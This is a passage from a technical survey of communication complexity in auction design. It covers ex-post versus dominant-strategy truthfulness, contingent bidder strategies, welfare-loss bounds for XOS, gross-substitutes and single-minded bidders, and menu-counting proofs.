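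The best truthful auction again asks for the whole list of matching bundles, draws one at random and charges the buyer the full value. If many distributions shared one short protocol, the buyer with the higher value could imitate the one with the lower value. The two together would then pay at most 2 on average, compared with a total value of 5/2, which gives the 80% limit. A one-bit auction reaches 80% by offering all the items together for a price of 1, so proving a limit below 80% would require a different example.

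Earlier research showed that simple auctions can earn a constant fraction of the highest possible revenue when items are independent and valuations are subadditive, a class that includes XOS. According to Rubinstein and Zhao, nobody before them had shown that this fraction must stay below 100%. They show that it must, if "simple" means needing little communication.

The polylog(m) protocol described earlier shows that the lower bound no longer holds for unit-demand buyers when items are independent and the seller accepts a small loss in revenue. The paper behind that protocol, *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (Kothari et al., 2019), gave the first subexponential upper bound on how complex a nearly optimal menu has to be when several items are for sale.

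Nobody seems to know how much communication an auction needs to earn exactly the maximum revenue from a unit-demand buyer with independent items. The best general upper bound is O(m log m), and Rubinstein and Zhao listed the question as open in 2021, with an exponential gap between the known bounds. Their method cannot close the gap by raising the lower bound, because it would also rule out auctions that use little communication and earn almost the maximum revenue, and such auctions exist in this case.

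### How far the lower bound reaches

The proof shows that most of the distributions in the family are hard, but it does not identify a particular hard one. The distributions also take an enormous amount of information to describe. In the photograph auction, the agency would have to know a value for each of 2¹⁰⁰ lists, which it could never estimate from past sales.

The counting argument cannot prove that a distribution needs more than O(log m) bits of communication if the distribution can be described with a number of bits polynomial in m. There are few enough such distributions that trees of depth proportional to log m outnumber them. Some of these distributions may still need more communication, but proving it would take another method.

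The constant hidden in Ω(m) also becomes very small when the seller wants only a small fraction of the revenue. Suppose each value is half the next higher one. Lowering the limit for a shared tree to 10% then requires 20 different values, with the highest 524,288 times the lowest. Buyers' lists must overlap so little that even the buyer with the highest value would not name a false list to get the lowest price. By the same estimate as before, guaranteeing 2¹⁰⁰ such lists would require about 660 trillion photographs instead of 60,000.

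All these auctions have only one buyer. The lower bound also holds in the worst case for auctions with more bidders, since the others might want nothing, but it does not show how much communication a seller needs when several bidders compete for the same items.

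## Truthfulness against opponents who behave arbitrarily

A single buyer has no rivals to worry about. With two or more bidders, dominant-strategy truthfulness can require exponentially more communication than ex-post truthfulness.

### Replies that depend on what Alice said

A second-price auction is only ex-post truthful when bids are requested in sequence, as the spoken painting auction showed. In the version that Rubinstein and colleagues use, Bob answers a bid of 8 with 9 and every other bid with 1. If Alice's value is 8, she loses the auction by bidding honestly, but if she bids 9, she wins at a price of 1 and gains 7.

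When the bidders speak in turn, Bob learns something about Alice's type while he can still choose between a reply that is good for her and one that is bad. Qiu calls a plan that exploits this a *contingent strategy*. Sealed bids prevent such strategies. So does a price that rises continuously until one bidder drops out, as Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák (2022) point out in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*.

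For ex-post truthfulness, the participants can compute the payments in a separate protocol. This doesn't always work when opponents can use contingent strategies. For example, Bob could base his messages in the payment protocol on what Alice said while they were computing the outcome.

### From one lot to two

Rubinstein and colleagues looked for a rule that Alice and Bob can compute with little communication only if Alice tells Bob a lot about her type. Their first attempt is an auction of m items in which each bidder gets half. With 20 items, there are 92,378 ways to split them into two halves of ten. Alice cares about only one of these splits. She values one of its halves at 4, the other at 1, and every other set of ten items at 0. In every split, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0.

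The rule maximizes welfare by using Alice's split, giving Bob the half he prefers and leaving Alice the other. Total welfare is then 9 or 6, while any other division gives at most 5. No payments are necessary.

Bob would need 92,378 bits to describe his type, one for each split. As in the Index problem, the protocol is much shorter if Alice speaks first. But if she is supposed to name the half she values at 4, Bob might always claim whichever half she names, and then she would do better to name the other one. Instead, she can name only the split, in 17 bits, without saying which half she prefers. Bob then picks a half with one more bit. If Alice named any other split, she would get a bundle worth 0 to her whatever Bob replied, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

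Rubinstein and colleagues then sell two such lots together. Each bidder's value for both is the sum of their values for each lot, and Alice now has one split in each lot. Suppose she names both splits and Bob plans to reply as follows.

| What Alice names | What Bob leaves her | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Her true split in both lots | The worse half of each lot | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Her true split in the first lot, a false one in the second | The better half of the first lot, a worthless half of the second | 4 + 0 = 4 |

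Alice gains by lying because the better half of one lot is worth more to her than the worse halves of both. With a single lot, a lie would have left her with nothing. She can still gain by lying if the first lot is sold before the second is started, because Bob can base his choice in the second lot on what she said about the first. He can leave her the worse half of each lot if she named her true split in the first, and the better half of the second lot if she named a false one, so lying again gets her 4 instead of 2.

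The protocol is still ex-post truthful, and it uses 36 bits for two lots of 20 items. In general it uses O(m) bits, while Rubinstein and colleagues prove that every dominant-strategy truthful protocol for a slightly extended version of this rule needs exponentially many bits in m. For two lots of 20 items without payments, their proof gives a minimum of about 4,600 bits. This minimum also covers protocols that hide messages from the bidders, which can save at most half of the bits.

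### Why the proof cannot stop at Alice's first message

Some protocols ask Alice a harmless question first, so Bob's contingent strategy can't always be built on the first thing she reveals. For example, a protocol could begin by asking Bob which half he prefers in one particular split of each lot, and then ask Alice whether those are her two splits. She has no reason to lie, because Bob can no longer change his answers for these splits. A protocol could also ask Bob whether his preferences in the first lot match a particular list of 92,378 favorites. If he says yes, Alice knows what she can get from the first lot, and the 18-bit protocol is safe for the second lot.

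Rubinstein and colleagues therefore follow the whole protocol. At each point, they consider every pair made of one split from each lot. A pair is *open* if Bob's messages so far leave all four combinations of favorites in its two splits possible. If Alice's pair is open, Bob can still use the plan in the table. To prevent the plan from working, Alice must send the same message for this pair as for every other pair that shares one split with it.

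Alice must therefore send the same message for all open pairs. If one open pair consists of splits A and B and another of C and D, the pair of A and D shares a split with each, so she must send the same message for all three. This means her messages cannot help identify her pair while it is open.

Only Bob's messages can close pairs. If each lot has K splits and the protocol uses C bits, then for most of Bob's types at most 10KC of the K² pairs are closed at the end. If C is below K/10, some pairs remain open for these types, and the messages do not identify which of them is Alice's. The outcome depends on her pair, so the protocol cannot have computed the rule.

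Rubinstein and colleagues rule out payments that would remove Alice's reason to lie. For example, if honesty could leave her with an outcome worth 7 and a lie could bring her one worth 8, paying her an extra 2 whenever the first outcome occurs would remove the temptation. They exclude such payments by giving Alice additional types that value everything in a lot at zero. An Alice who values both lots at zero would lie to get any payment that depended on her messages, so her payments cannot depend on them.

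### Identical items and gross substitutes

The auction of two lots is artificial, but Dobzinski and colleagues find similar gaps in two standard settings. In the first, m identical items are for sale, and each additional item adds no more to a bidder's value than the one before. With two bidders, the best allocation is at the point where another item would be worth less to Alice than to Bob. Binary search finds this point among a million items in about 20 steps, and a few more values determine the VCG payments. This mechanism is ex-post truthful, but a dominant-strategy mechanism that charges nothing for an empty bundle needs at least on the order of m log m bits, about as many as it takes to describe a bidder's whole valuation.

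For example, suppose four bottles of wine are for sale, and Alice and Bob each have two possible types.

| Type | First bottle | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, less keen | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Alice, keener | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Bob, less keen | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob, keener | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Each should get two bottles in all four cases. Under VCG payments, Bob pays what the other two bottles would have been worth to Alice, which is 6 or 9. Alice pays 4 or 5.

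Suppose Bob's first message reveals his type, while Alice's first message is the same for both of her types. Alice can then wait for Bob's message before choosing which type to imitate. If she plans to act keener when Bob is honest than when he lies, he pays 9 for being honest and 6 for lying. To prevent this, Alice's first message has to fix Bob's price for two bottles. Similar arguments apply to other ways of dividing the items, so her first message must fix so many prices that one can reconstruct her valuation from it and a few of her values.

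The same argument applies to Bob, so his first message must show his type even though his type does not affect who gets what. If Alice's first message distinguishes between any of her types, Bob could make her price depend on that message unless his own first message fixes the price. Her price is 4 for one of his types and 5 for the other, so his first message must differ between them. In a protocol with no superfluous steps, some bidder's first message must be informative, and the other bidder must commit to a price at the same moment.

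The proof for gross substitutes has the same structure. There are doubly exponentially many such valuations, so a first message that identifies one takes exponentially many bits. Even for two bidders, a dominant-strategy mechanism that maximizes welfare needs a number of bits exponential in m, while an ex-post truthful one needs only polynomially many.

How much more communication dominant-strategy truthfulness requires than ex-post truthfulness depends on the class of valuations. Dobzinski proved in 2016 that if two bidders may have any XOS valuation, every ex-post truthful mechanism has a dominant-strategy version that uses only polynomially more communication. Dobzinski and colleagues show that this equivalence fails for three bidders. They construct a rule for bidders with general valuations that takes c bits to compute with an ex-post truthful protocol and a number of bits exponential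 in c with a dominant-strategy one.

For identical items, the heavy communication comes from requiring the exact optimum. Suppose two bidders want a million items and the auctioneer accepts a loss of 1% of the welfare. The auctioneer can pack the items into 400 boxes of 2,500, ask both bidders to report simultaneously their values for every number of boxes, pick the best division of the boxes, and charge VCG payments. The loss is small because the best allocation of the items can be converted to whole boxes by rounding the smaller share up. The bidder with the larger share has at least 500,000 items and gives up fewer than 2,500 of them. Those items add the least to that bidder's value, so the loss is below 1%.

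### Protocols that are nearly simultaneous

Dominant-strategy mechanisms do not have to be simultaneous. Dobzinski and colleagues describe an auction that we can picture as a sale of paintings and sculptures, where Alice can win only a painting and Bob only a sculpture. Alice's value for one particular sculpture determines which two sculptures Bob may choose between, and Bob's value for one particular painting determines which two paintings Alice may choose between. Both announce these values at once, and then each picks the item they prefer. Honesty is a dominant strategy because neither bidder can influence their own options. The auction takes O(log m) bits, but a simultaneous protocol would need Ω(m log m), since the bidders would not yet know which two items to compare.

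When bidders may have any valuation, a mechanism can make much less use of a second round. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that, roughly speaking, the mechanism must decide each bidder's allocation and payment immediately after that bidder's first informative message, unless the bidder sends a special message that postpones the decision. An ascending auction for a fixed bundle works this way, with "I'm still in" as the special message.

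Researchers use this near-simultaneity to prove that short dominant-strategy mechanisms lose welfare. They show that a short mechanism with high welfare would yield a short simultaneous protocol with high welfare, and then that no such protocol exists. With this method, Dobzinski and colleagues proved that deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms of polynomial length lose a factor of nearly m in welfare for general valuations. They left open whether such mechanisms could get close to full welfare for gross-substitutes bidders.

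### How much welfare a short protocol loses

Qiu settled that question in October 2026. The results below apply to deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms that use at most 2^γ bits, where γ lies between log m and m. For example, a protocol that uses m³ bits has γ = 3 log₂ m.

| Bidders' values | Factor of welfare lost, dominant-strategy | Factor lost if bidders are honest, polynomial length |
|---|---|---|
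| General | Θ(m/γ) | About √m |
| XOS | Ω((m/γ)^(1/5)) | Constant |
| Gross substitutes | Ω((m/γ)^(1/7)) | None |

The bound for general valuations is tight, because a 2024 mechanism by Qiu and Weinberg achieves it. More communication helps very little, since squaring the number of bits doubles γ, which only halves the loss. For gross substitutes, the guaranteed loss grows slowly with m, because the bound doubles only when m/γ grows 128-fold.

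Qiu's proof starts from an auction that is hard for simultaneous protocols. The bidders are divided into groups, and each group has an exponentially long list of bundles. Each bundle on the list is valuable to exactly one member of the group. Every list has one special bundle, which does not overlap with the special bundles of other groups. Most of the items in the remaining bundles come from a small pool that all groups share. Nearly all the welfare therefore comes from giving each special bundle to the one member who values it.

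Only the auctioneer knows which bundles are special. This is a version of the Index problem in which the bidders hold a long string and the auctioneer holds the position. If all bidders must speak at the same time, they have to describe a large part of their lists, which takes exponentially many bits.

The rest of the proof shows that a short dominant-strategy mechanism would solve this problem in its first round. For XOS and gross-substitutes bidders, Qiu adds one more item, which we can call the trophy. Suppose Alice is the first bidder whose messages reveal anything, and Bob's first message is the same however much he values the trophy. He could then let Alice win it cheaply after one of her messages and outbid her after another. If the second message were her honest one, she would prefer to send the first. To prevent this, Bob's first message must change at some point as his value for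 the trophy increases, and the same is true of every other bidder except Alice.

Bob's types just below and just above that point have almost the same preferences but send different first messages. The other bidders could therefore treat him badly after his honest message and normally after the other one. Honesty is still best for him only if, however badly they treat him, it gets him nearly as much as he would get by sending the other message and being treated normally.

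The guarantee also has to be large enough to show who should get the special bundle. Qiu ensures this by randomly doubling the value of a few bundles on each bidder's list. A short first message can't rule out many of the possible doublings, so the special bundle's value could nearly always still be doubled. Suppose this bundle is worth 100 to Bob, and he wins it and pays at most 100. If it were worth 200 to him, he could act as if it were worth 100 and gain at least 100. Honesty must therefore gain him at least 100 when the bundle is worth 200, and by the previous argument it must guarantee him nearly that much. By looking for types that fit each first message and have a large guarantee, the auctioneer can identify the right bidder in most groups without a second round.

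The proof assumes that honest bidders never lose money and that the auctioneer never pays a bidder. The first assumption means Bob pays at most 100 for a bundle worth 100 to him. The second ensures that Alice gains nothing when Bob outbids her for the trophy. Qiu's results leave open whether auctioneers could avoid the loss by compensating losing bidders.

The bounds also concern auctions far larger than any real one. For gross substitutes, the proof gives a loss of at least (m/γ)^(1/7) divided by 800, which exceeds 1 only if m, the number of items, is more than 2 · 10²⁰. Bidders' values must also be allowed to vary enormously. With ten items, they may already exceed 10¹⁵⁰, although a bidder can write each value in a number of bits proportional to m.

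The true loss may be much larger than the lower bounds for XOS and gross substitutes. The best known deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms lose a factor of roughly √m. Qiu notes that the current method cannot prove a loss that large for subadditive bidders or any narrower class, because simultaneous protocols that ignore incentives lose only a factor of about m^(1/3).

### Two bidders

With two bidders, the loss can't grow with m, because the auctioneer can sell all the items as one bundle in a second-price auction. This auction is dominant-strategy truthful and achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

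Qiu proves that no mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy can reach 99.99% with a protocol of less than exponential length. This holds even if the mechanism may toss coins, provided that honesty is dominant for every result of the tosses. The bidders in the proof have *weighted matroid-rank* valuations, a subclass of gross substitutes. In the earlier example of cables between cities, each cable would have its own weight, and a bundle would be worth the largest total weight of any loop-free selection from it.

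In the hard cases, Alice's valuation encodes exponentially many bits and Bob's encodes a position. The bit at that position determines which of them should get a certain group of items. Two extra items, one mainly for each bidder, make Alice's price depend on Bob's type. If Alice's first message is informative, Bob's first message must determine this price. His message therefore depends on his type, and Alice could exploit it unless her first message usually reveals the right bit. Since she does not yet know Bob's position, her message must reveal most of her bits. The language model GPT 5.6 Pro helped with Qiu's proofs and largely generated this one after being given the corresponding proof for simultaneous protocols.

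Qiu also gives a randomized dominant-strategy mechanism that guarantees about 61.8% of the best welfare for two submodular bidders. No truthful mechanism of polynomial length, even an ex-post one, had previously guaranteed more than 50% in this setting. Qiu's mechanism gives each item to Alice for free with probability 0.382, gives it to Bob for free with the same probability, and otherwise puts it up for sale. Both bidders then report how much each item for sale would add to the value of the items they already have. The higher bidder for an item may buy it at the lower bid, and each bidder buys whichever they want of the items available to them.

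Honesty is a dominant strategy because a bidder's report affects only which items the bidder has the right to buy, not the prices the bidder pays. An honest report secures this right for every item that would add more value than its price. No other item is worth buying, because with submodular values it would add no more after further purchases.

Giving away some of the items at random helps because the sale can leave items unsold. Suppose Alice and Bob each need only one of two hotel rooms. Alice values either room at 10, and Bob at 9. If both rooms are for sale, Alice earns the right to buy both but buys only one. The other stays empty, and welfare is 10 instead of 19. If the auctioneer gave each room to a random bidder, average welfare would be 14.25. The sale does best when values are nearly additive and the random gifts do best when they are not, so the probabilities of selling and giving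 away balance the two cases.

### Whether the protection is worth its price

A contingent strategy can be costly for the bidder who uses it. If Bob's value for the painting is 1 and he answers Alice's bid of 8 with 9, he pays 8 for something worth 1 to him. To profit from lying, Alice would also need to know Bob's plan, and she loses nothing by being honest unless her value is exactly 8. If bidders are competent and care only about their own gains, an auctioneer might reasonably settle for ex-post truthfulness.

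Other contingent strategies are sensible. Suppose both bidders in the wine auction are the less keen types, and Alice announces her values before Bob announces his. Before the auction, Bob promises to report zero for the third and fourth bottles if Alice does, and to be honest otherwise. If both are honest, Alice pays 4 and Bob pays 6. If Alice accepts his offer, they still get two bottles each, but neither pays anything. Bob has no reason to break his promise, because the values he reports for the last two bottles affect only Alice's price. The auction is ex-post truthful, yet both bidders gain from this arrangement and the seller loses 10. With sealed bids, Bob could not make his report depend on Alice's, so she would gain nothing by lowering hers.

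An auctioneer cannot simply forbid such behavior. In the painting auction, each of Bob's two possible replies is consistent with some honest type, but no single honest type would give both. The auctioneer sees only one reply, so Bob appears honest. To check both, the auctioneer would have to collect Bob's whole plan in advance. The general conversion to a simultaneous protocol does this, and it can take exponentially many bits.

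The welfare loss from requiring dominant-strategy truthfulness depends heavily on what is for sale. The loss is small for identical items with decreasing marginal values. In many other settings, auctioneers would lose nothing compared with the mechanisms they have now, because almost all known deterministic truthful mechanisms for combinatorial auctions are already dominant-strategy truthful. According to Dobzinski and colleagues, bidders in these mechanisms report in the first round their values for every bundle they might win. The loss is large for gross substitutes, where an ex-post truthful mechanism can guarantee full welfare but a deterministic dominant-strategy one cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of it.

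Defending against this behavior might require less communication if bidders talk privately with the auctioneer, since Bob can't react to messages he doesn't hear. But bidders must trust the auctioneer not to leak anything. Dobzinski and colleagues know of only one mechanism that benefits from private communication, and it is for auctions with several copies of each item.

Randomization helps much more. For general valuations, a randomized dominant-strategy mechanism of polynomial length loses a factor of only about √m, compared with nearly m for deterministic ones. For XOS bidders, Qiu cites a randomized mechanism that loses a factor of about (log log m)². For two bidders with weighted matroid-rank valuations, Qiu proves only that randomized mechanisms must lose at least 0.01%, but no known mechanism comes close to losing that little.

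## Approximately efficient combinatorial auctions with limited communication

The lower bounds for dominant-strategy auctions do not apply to ex-post truthful ones, and nobody has proved a comparable loss for those. This section covers how much welfare an auction can guarantee with a number of bits polynomial in m when the designer may choose any rule, and whether truthfulness lowers that guarantee. The table lists the best known guarantees, either as a fraction of the highest welfare or as the factor lost.

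| Bidders' values | Honest bidders | Truthful, deterministic | Truthful, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Factor of about √m lost | O(m/log m) lost | Factor of about √m lost |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | O(√(m/log m)) lost | A power of log log m lost |
| XOS | 1 − 1/e, or 63% | O(√(m/log m)) lost | O(log log m) lost |
| Submodular | Slightly more than 63% | O(√(m/log m)) lost | O(log log m) lost |
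| Gross substitutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No protocol of polynomial length can beat the figures for honest bidders, except perhaps for submodular values, where the best achievable figure could be as high as 82%. For a million items, √(m/log m) is about 224 and log log m is about 4, ignoring constant factors.

### VCG on a restricted set of allocations

The VCG mechanism needs the exact best allocation, and finding it takes exponential communication for every class in the table except gross substitutes. Charging VCG payments for an approximately best allocation does not guarantee truthfulness. The payments make every bidder want the highest total welfare, so if the algorithm misses a better allocation, a bidder may gain from a false report that leads the algorithm to it.

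Designers can avoid this by fixing a list of allocations before the auction and always choosing the best one on the list. Lying then can't lead to a better allocation, because the mechanism only chooses from the list. Researchers call such mechanisms "VCG-based" or "maximal-in-range". If a protocol finds the best allocation on the list when bidders are honest, running it n + 1 times also gives the payments.

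The list must be short enough to search but always contain a good allocation. For subadditive bidders, a simple list contains every allocation that gives all the items to one bidder or at most one item to each. With m items, each bidder then reports only m + 1 values. Suppose there are 10,000 items, and call a bundle in the best allocation large if it has at least 100 items. At most 100 bidders get large bundles. If these bundles account for at least half of the welfare, one of them is worth at least 1/200 of the total, and giving its owner all the items preserves at least that much. Otherwise, the small bundles account for at least half. By subadditivity, each small bundle contains an item worth at least 1/100 of the bundle, so giving each owner just that item also preserves at least 1/200 of the total. In general, this mechanism achieves welfare within a factor of 2√m of the best possible.

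With general valuations, single items may be worthless on their own, so this argument fails. An older mechanism divides the items into k bundles and asks each bidder for 2ᵏ values, one for every combination of bundles. It loses a factor of about m/√k. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) reduces this to m/k by dividing the items in many different ways and using whichever division works best.

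Suppose there are 1,000 items and ten boxes of 100. A random packing puts ten given items into ten different boxes with a probability of about 1/2,600. With about 142,000 random packings, every set of ten items is likely to be separated by at least one. If the bundles in the best allocation are ranked by value per item and taken from the top until they contain more than ten items in total, the bundles taken provide at least 1% of the allocation's welfare. If the last one accounts for at least half of that, its owner can get everything. Otherwise, the others account for at least half and contain at most ten items in total, so some packing separates those items and each owner can get the boxes containing their items. The mechanism therefore preserves at least 1/200 of the welfare. Each bidder reports about 145 million values, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 for a full description.

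For subadditive bidders, Qiu and Weinberg divide the items into larger groups and then pack each group into boxes. This improves on the simple list by a factor of √log m.

They also prove that VCG-based mechanisms cannot do much better. Every such mechanism that uses polynomial communication loses at least a factor proportional to m/log m for general valuations and √m/log m for submodular ones. Earlier proofs of this kind show that if a list contains good enough allocations, it must include every way of dividing some sizable set of items among some of the bidders. Finding the best allocation on the list is then as hard as maximizing welfare exactly for those items.

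The best known deterministic truthful mechanisms that use polynomial communication have always been VCG-based, and some researchers conjecture that no other kind can do better. Qiu and Weinberg confirm this for mechanisms that can ask bidders only for the values of particular bundles. The conjecture is still open for unrestricted communication, where some truthful mechanisms are not VCG-based.

### Posted prices

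One of these mechanisms sets a price for each item and lets bidders, one at a time, buy their favorite bundle at those prices from what is left. Bidders cannot influence the prices they face, so they do best by being honest. The difficulty is choosing good prices without knowing the bidders' values.

A good price p for a single painting is one at which it sells with probability 1/2. Suppose the bidders' values are random and independent. Average revenue is then p/2. Each bidder finds the painting still unsold with probability at least 1/2, so the bidders' average gains add up to at least half the average amount by which the highest value exceeds p. Average revenue and gains together are therefore at least half the average highest value.

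Rubinstein and Singla extend this idea to XOS bidders and many items. Roughly speaking, they draw prices at random so that each item sells about half the time. If the bidders' values come from independent but unknown distributions, O(log log m) samples from each distribution are enough to learn such prices and guarantee nearly half of the best average welfare. An earlier mechanism with the same guarantee needed a number of samples polynomial in the size of the auction.

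The guarantee in the table assumes no distribution over valuations. The mechanism takes the bidders in random order and posts either a price for each item or one price for all of them together. It loses a factor of O(log log m) on average for any XOS valuations, and it is truthful for every outcome of its coin tosses. The corresponding loss was O(log² m) in 2006, O(√log m) in 2016 and O((log log m)²) in 2021. It is not known whether a constant factor is possible.

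### Few bits mean few menus

A proof that truthfulness reduces welfare must rule out every truthful mechanism, not just familiar kinds. Dobzinski found a way to do this by counting menus. He defines the *taxation complexity* of a mechanism as the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of different menus that any one bidder might face. The length and complexity of each menu don't matter.

With general valuations, the taxation complexity is at most about the number of bits the mechanism uses. To see why, suppose that every bundle has a finite price. For each menu Alice might face, consider the type whose value for every bundle equals its price on that menu. When she faces this menu, she gains nothing, whichever bundle she takes. Now suppose Alice sends one extra bit at the end of the protocol to report whether her gain is positive.

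Each menu, paired with its own type, must lead to a different leaf. If two menus led to the same leaf, then by the rectangle argument each menu paired with the other's type would lead there too, and the last bit would always be 0. But the menus must differ somewhere. If, for example, an apple costs 3 on one menu and 4 on the other, the type who values it at 4 gains at least 1 from the cheaper menu, so the last bit is 1. A mechanism of c bits can therefore have at most 2ᶜ⁺¹ menus, and a more careful proof lowers this bound to 2ᶜ.

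The proof requires types whose values match the menu, so it fails for gross substitutes. In the earlier VCG menu, an apple cost 1, a pear cost 2 and both together cost 5, but no gross-substitutes bidder values two items at more than the sum of their separate values. VCG for two gross-substitutes bidders takes polynomial communication even though it has a doubly exponential number of menus. Subadditive bidders cannot have values that match the example menu either, but adding the same large amount to the value of every nonempty bundle makes the values subadditive and preserves the argument. For XOS bidders, Dobzinski proves that the taxation complexity is at most m(c + 1).

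He also shows that, for general, subadditive and XOS valuations, the other bidders can find a bidder's whole menu with only polynomially more communication than the auction uses. But under the arbitrary rules discussed earlier, finding the menu could be exponentially harder than running the mechanism.

### From menus to simultaneous messages

If a two-bidder auction uses only a small number of menus, the bidders don't need to communicate back and forth. Alice and Bob can simultaneously send the auctioneer the index of the menu each sets for the other. The auctioneer doesn't know what they would choose from these menus, but can still find an allocation at least as good as the original auction's.

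Suppose first that there are never any ties. The auctioneer considers every type of Alice's that would give Bob the menu he faces, and works out what each would choose from the menu Alice faces. Alice gets every item that any of these types would choose, and Bob gets the rest. If one type would take the apple and another the fig, Alice gets both.

Bob still gets everything he would have received in the original auction. If Alice had any other type on the auctioneer's list, Bob would face the same menu and choose the same bundle, while Alice would choose that type's bundle. The auction never gives one item to two people, so Bob's bundle cannot contain any item that Alice would take under one of these types. Both bidders therefore keep their original bundles and may get extra items, which never lower welfare.

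This argument would fail if there were ties, because the original auction may break them using information beyond the menus. Dobzinski removes ties by adding tiny random amounts to the bidders' values, which lowers the welfare guarantee by an arbitrarily small amount.

The new protocol does not have to be truthful, so proving that short simultaneous protocols cannot reach a certain welfare even with honest bidders also proves that short truthful auctions for two bidders cannot reach it. This argument also works for randomized mechanisms that are truthful for every outcome of their coin tosses, but not for mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation. Dobzinski gives an example of a truthful-in-expectation mechanism with polynomial communication and exponential taxation complexity.

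### Two XOS bidders

Assadi and colleagues used this approach to prove that truthfulness lowers the 3/4 guarantee for two XOS bidders by at least 1/240. Specifically, a deterministic truthful auction needs exp(Ω(ε²m)) bits of communication to guarantee a 3/4 − 1/240 + ε fraction of the optimal welfare.

In their hard instance, each bidder has an exponentially long list of sets called *clauses*, and a bundle is worth the largest number of items it shares with any one clause. The instance builds on an earlier construction by Braverman, Mao and Weinberg. In that construction, with 600 items, Alice knows a set S of 300 items and Bob knows a set T of 300 items. The sets share 200 items, but neither bidder knows the other's set. Alice's clauses are random sets of 300 items that contain exactly 200 items from S, and Bob's are random sets of 300 items that contain exactly 200 from T.

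Two unrelated sets of 300 would share 150 items on average. S and T overlap more than that, so the clauses do too. One of Alice's clauses and one of Bob's share about 156 items, so together they cover about 444, just under 3/4 of the total.

Alice and Bob may each also have a *special clause*. The two special clauses have no item in common and together cover all 600 items, so they raise the best welfare from about 444 to 600. But Alice's special clause contains 200 items from S and Bob's contains 200 from T, so neither bidder can tell their special clause from their other clauses. If they could talk back and forth, they could tell each other S and T and then look for a clause with the right overlaps. But when they must send their messages simultaneously, they need exponentially many bits to reveal whether the special clauses exist.

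But an auctioneer does not need to know this. Suppose Alice gets a random clause from her list and Bob gets the other 300 items. If Bob has a special clause, he gets about 167 of its items, and welfare is about 467, or 78% of the best possible. If there are no special clauses, the same allocation is nearly optimal.

Assadi and colleagues therefore combine two copies of the construction on the same items. Both bidders have ordinary clauses from both copies, but special clauses from only one, chosen at random. The auctioneer has to find out which copy the special clauses come from, because an allocation that is good for one copy is not good for the other.

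For this to work, clauses from different copies must not fit together too well either. With 2,400 items, an ordinary clause of Alice's and an ordinary clause of Bob's cover at most about 1,788, whichever copies they come from. A special clause and an ordinary clause from the other copy cover about 1,790, which is 179/240 of the items, or 3/4 − 1/240. To get more welfare, the auctioneer must combine a special clause with a clause from the same copy, and such an allocation reveals which copy is special. Reaching the figure of 179/240 required choosing the overlaps carefully. In a simpler version, a special clause and an ordinary clause from the other copy cover exactly 1,800 items, or 3/4, so there is no gap.

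The gap is tiny, and the proof of the lower bound for simultaneous protocols assumes more than 10¹⁰/ε² items. Ruling out a guarantee of 3/4 itself requires ε = 1/240, which means about 6 · 10¹⁴ items.

Similarly, no randomized auction with polynomial communication can achieve a fraction of the optimal welfare that exceeds 179/240 by a constant with probability noticeably above one half. The proof does not limit average welfare, and it could not give a bound of 179/240 on it, because a randomized simultaneous protocol achieves 3/4 on average for valuations of the kind used here.

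### A third bidder

This approach cannot produce a large gap. Selling all the items as one bundle already guarantees half of the best welfare with two bidders, and the conversion to simultaneous messages doesn't work with three. The gap for two XOS bidders also doesn't extend to larger auctions. The best guarantee for n honest XOS bidders is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 3/4 for two bidders but 19/27 (about 70%) for three, already below 179/240.

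In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas, Weinberg and Zhang work with menus directly. Their bidders are either subadditive or *single-minded*. A single-minded bidder wants one particular set of items and places no value on any bundle that doesn't contain it. Three such bidders, if honest, can reach 1/2 of the best welfare with polynomial communication, but a deterministic truthful auction needs exponential communication to guarantee more than (√3 − 1)/2, or about 36.6%.

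The number comes from a dilemma about prices. Suppose Alice is single-minded and wants a set S, while Bob and Charlie have subadditive valuations and could together get welfare of 1,000. Let p be Alice's price for S.

- If Bob and Charlie need the items in S, the other items are worth almost nothing to them. Alice may value S at just over p and buy it, and welfare is then about p instead of 1,000.
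- If Bob and Charlie need only the other items, the best welfare is 1,000 plus Alice's value. Alice may value S at just under p and not buy it. Bob and Charlie then get only about 500, because finding a better division between them takes exponential communication.

With a price of 366, the auction reaches 366/1,000 in one case and 500/1,366 in the other, both about 36.6%. Any other price makes one of the two worse. The auction could avoid this tradeoff by setting a high price in the first case and a low one in the second, but then Alice's menu would have to reveal which case applies for every set she might want.

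A simplified version of the proof shows why this takes so many bits. It uses K ways of dividing the items into quarters, where K is exponential in m. Each of Bob's types has a favorite quarter in every division, which is worth almost as much to him as all the items together, while the other three quarters together are worth almost nothing. Charlie's types have the same form. Alice might want quarters 1 and 2 of some division. Her price should be high if Bob's and Charlie's favorites in that division are quarters 1 and 2, and low if they are 3 and 4.

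Consider the 4ᴷ cases in which Bob and Charlie have the same type. Suppose all four quarters of some division appeared as favorites among the cases at one leaf of a protocol that finds Alice's menu. By the rectangle argument, the leaf would also contain a case where Bob's and Charlie's favorites are 1 and 2 and a case where they are 3 and 4, so Alice's menu would be the same in both. To avoid this, each leaf can contain at most three favorites per division, and therefore at most 3ᴷ of the cases. The protocol therefore needs at least (4/3)ᴷ leaves, which requires about 0.415K bits of communication. Since finding a menu takes only polynomially more communication than running the auction, the auction must also use exponential communication.

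The simplified version is flawed because, once Alice says what she wants, Bob and Charlie know which division matters and can easily find their favorite quarters. The full proof adds a second layer of sets so that dividing the items well between Bob and Charlie stays hard even after Alice has spoken. It gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(√m/log m)) bits for a guarantee of 36.6% plus 12/log m, which is below 1/2 only when log m is about 90 or more.

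Ron and colleagues also consider two bidders who are either XOS or single-minded. No truthful auction of polynomial length can guarantee these bidders more than about 61.8% of the optimal welfare, while honest bidders can reach 3/4, a gap much larger than 1/240.

### When simple bidders make the problem harder

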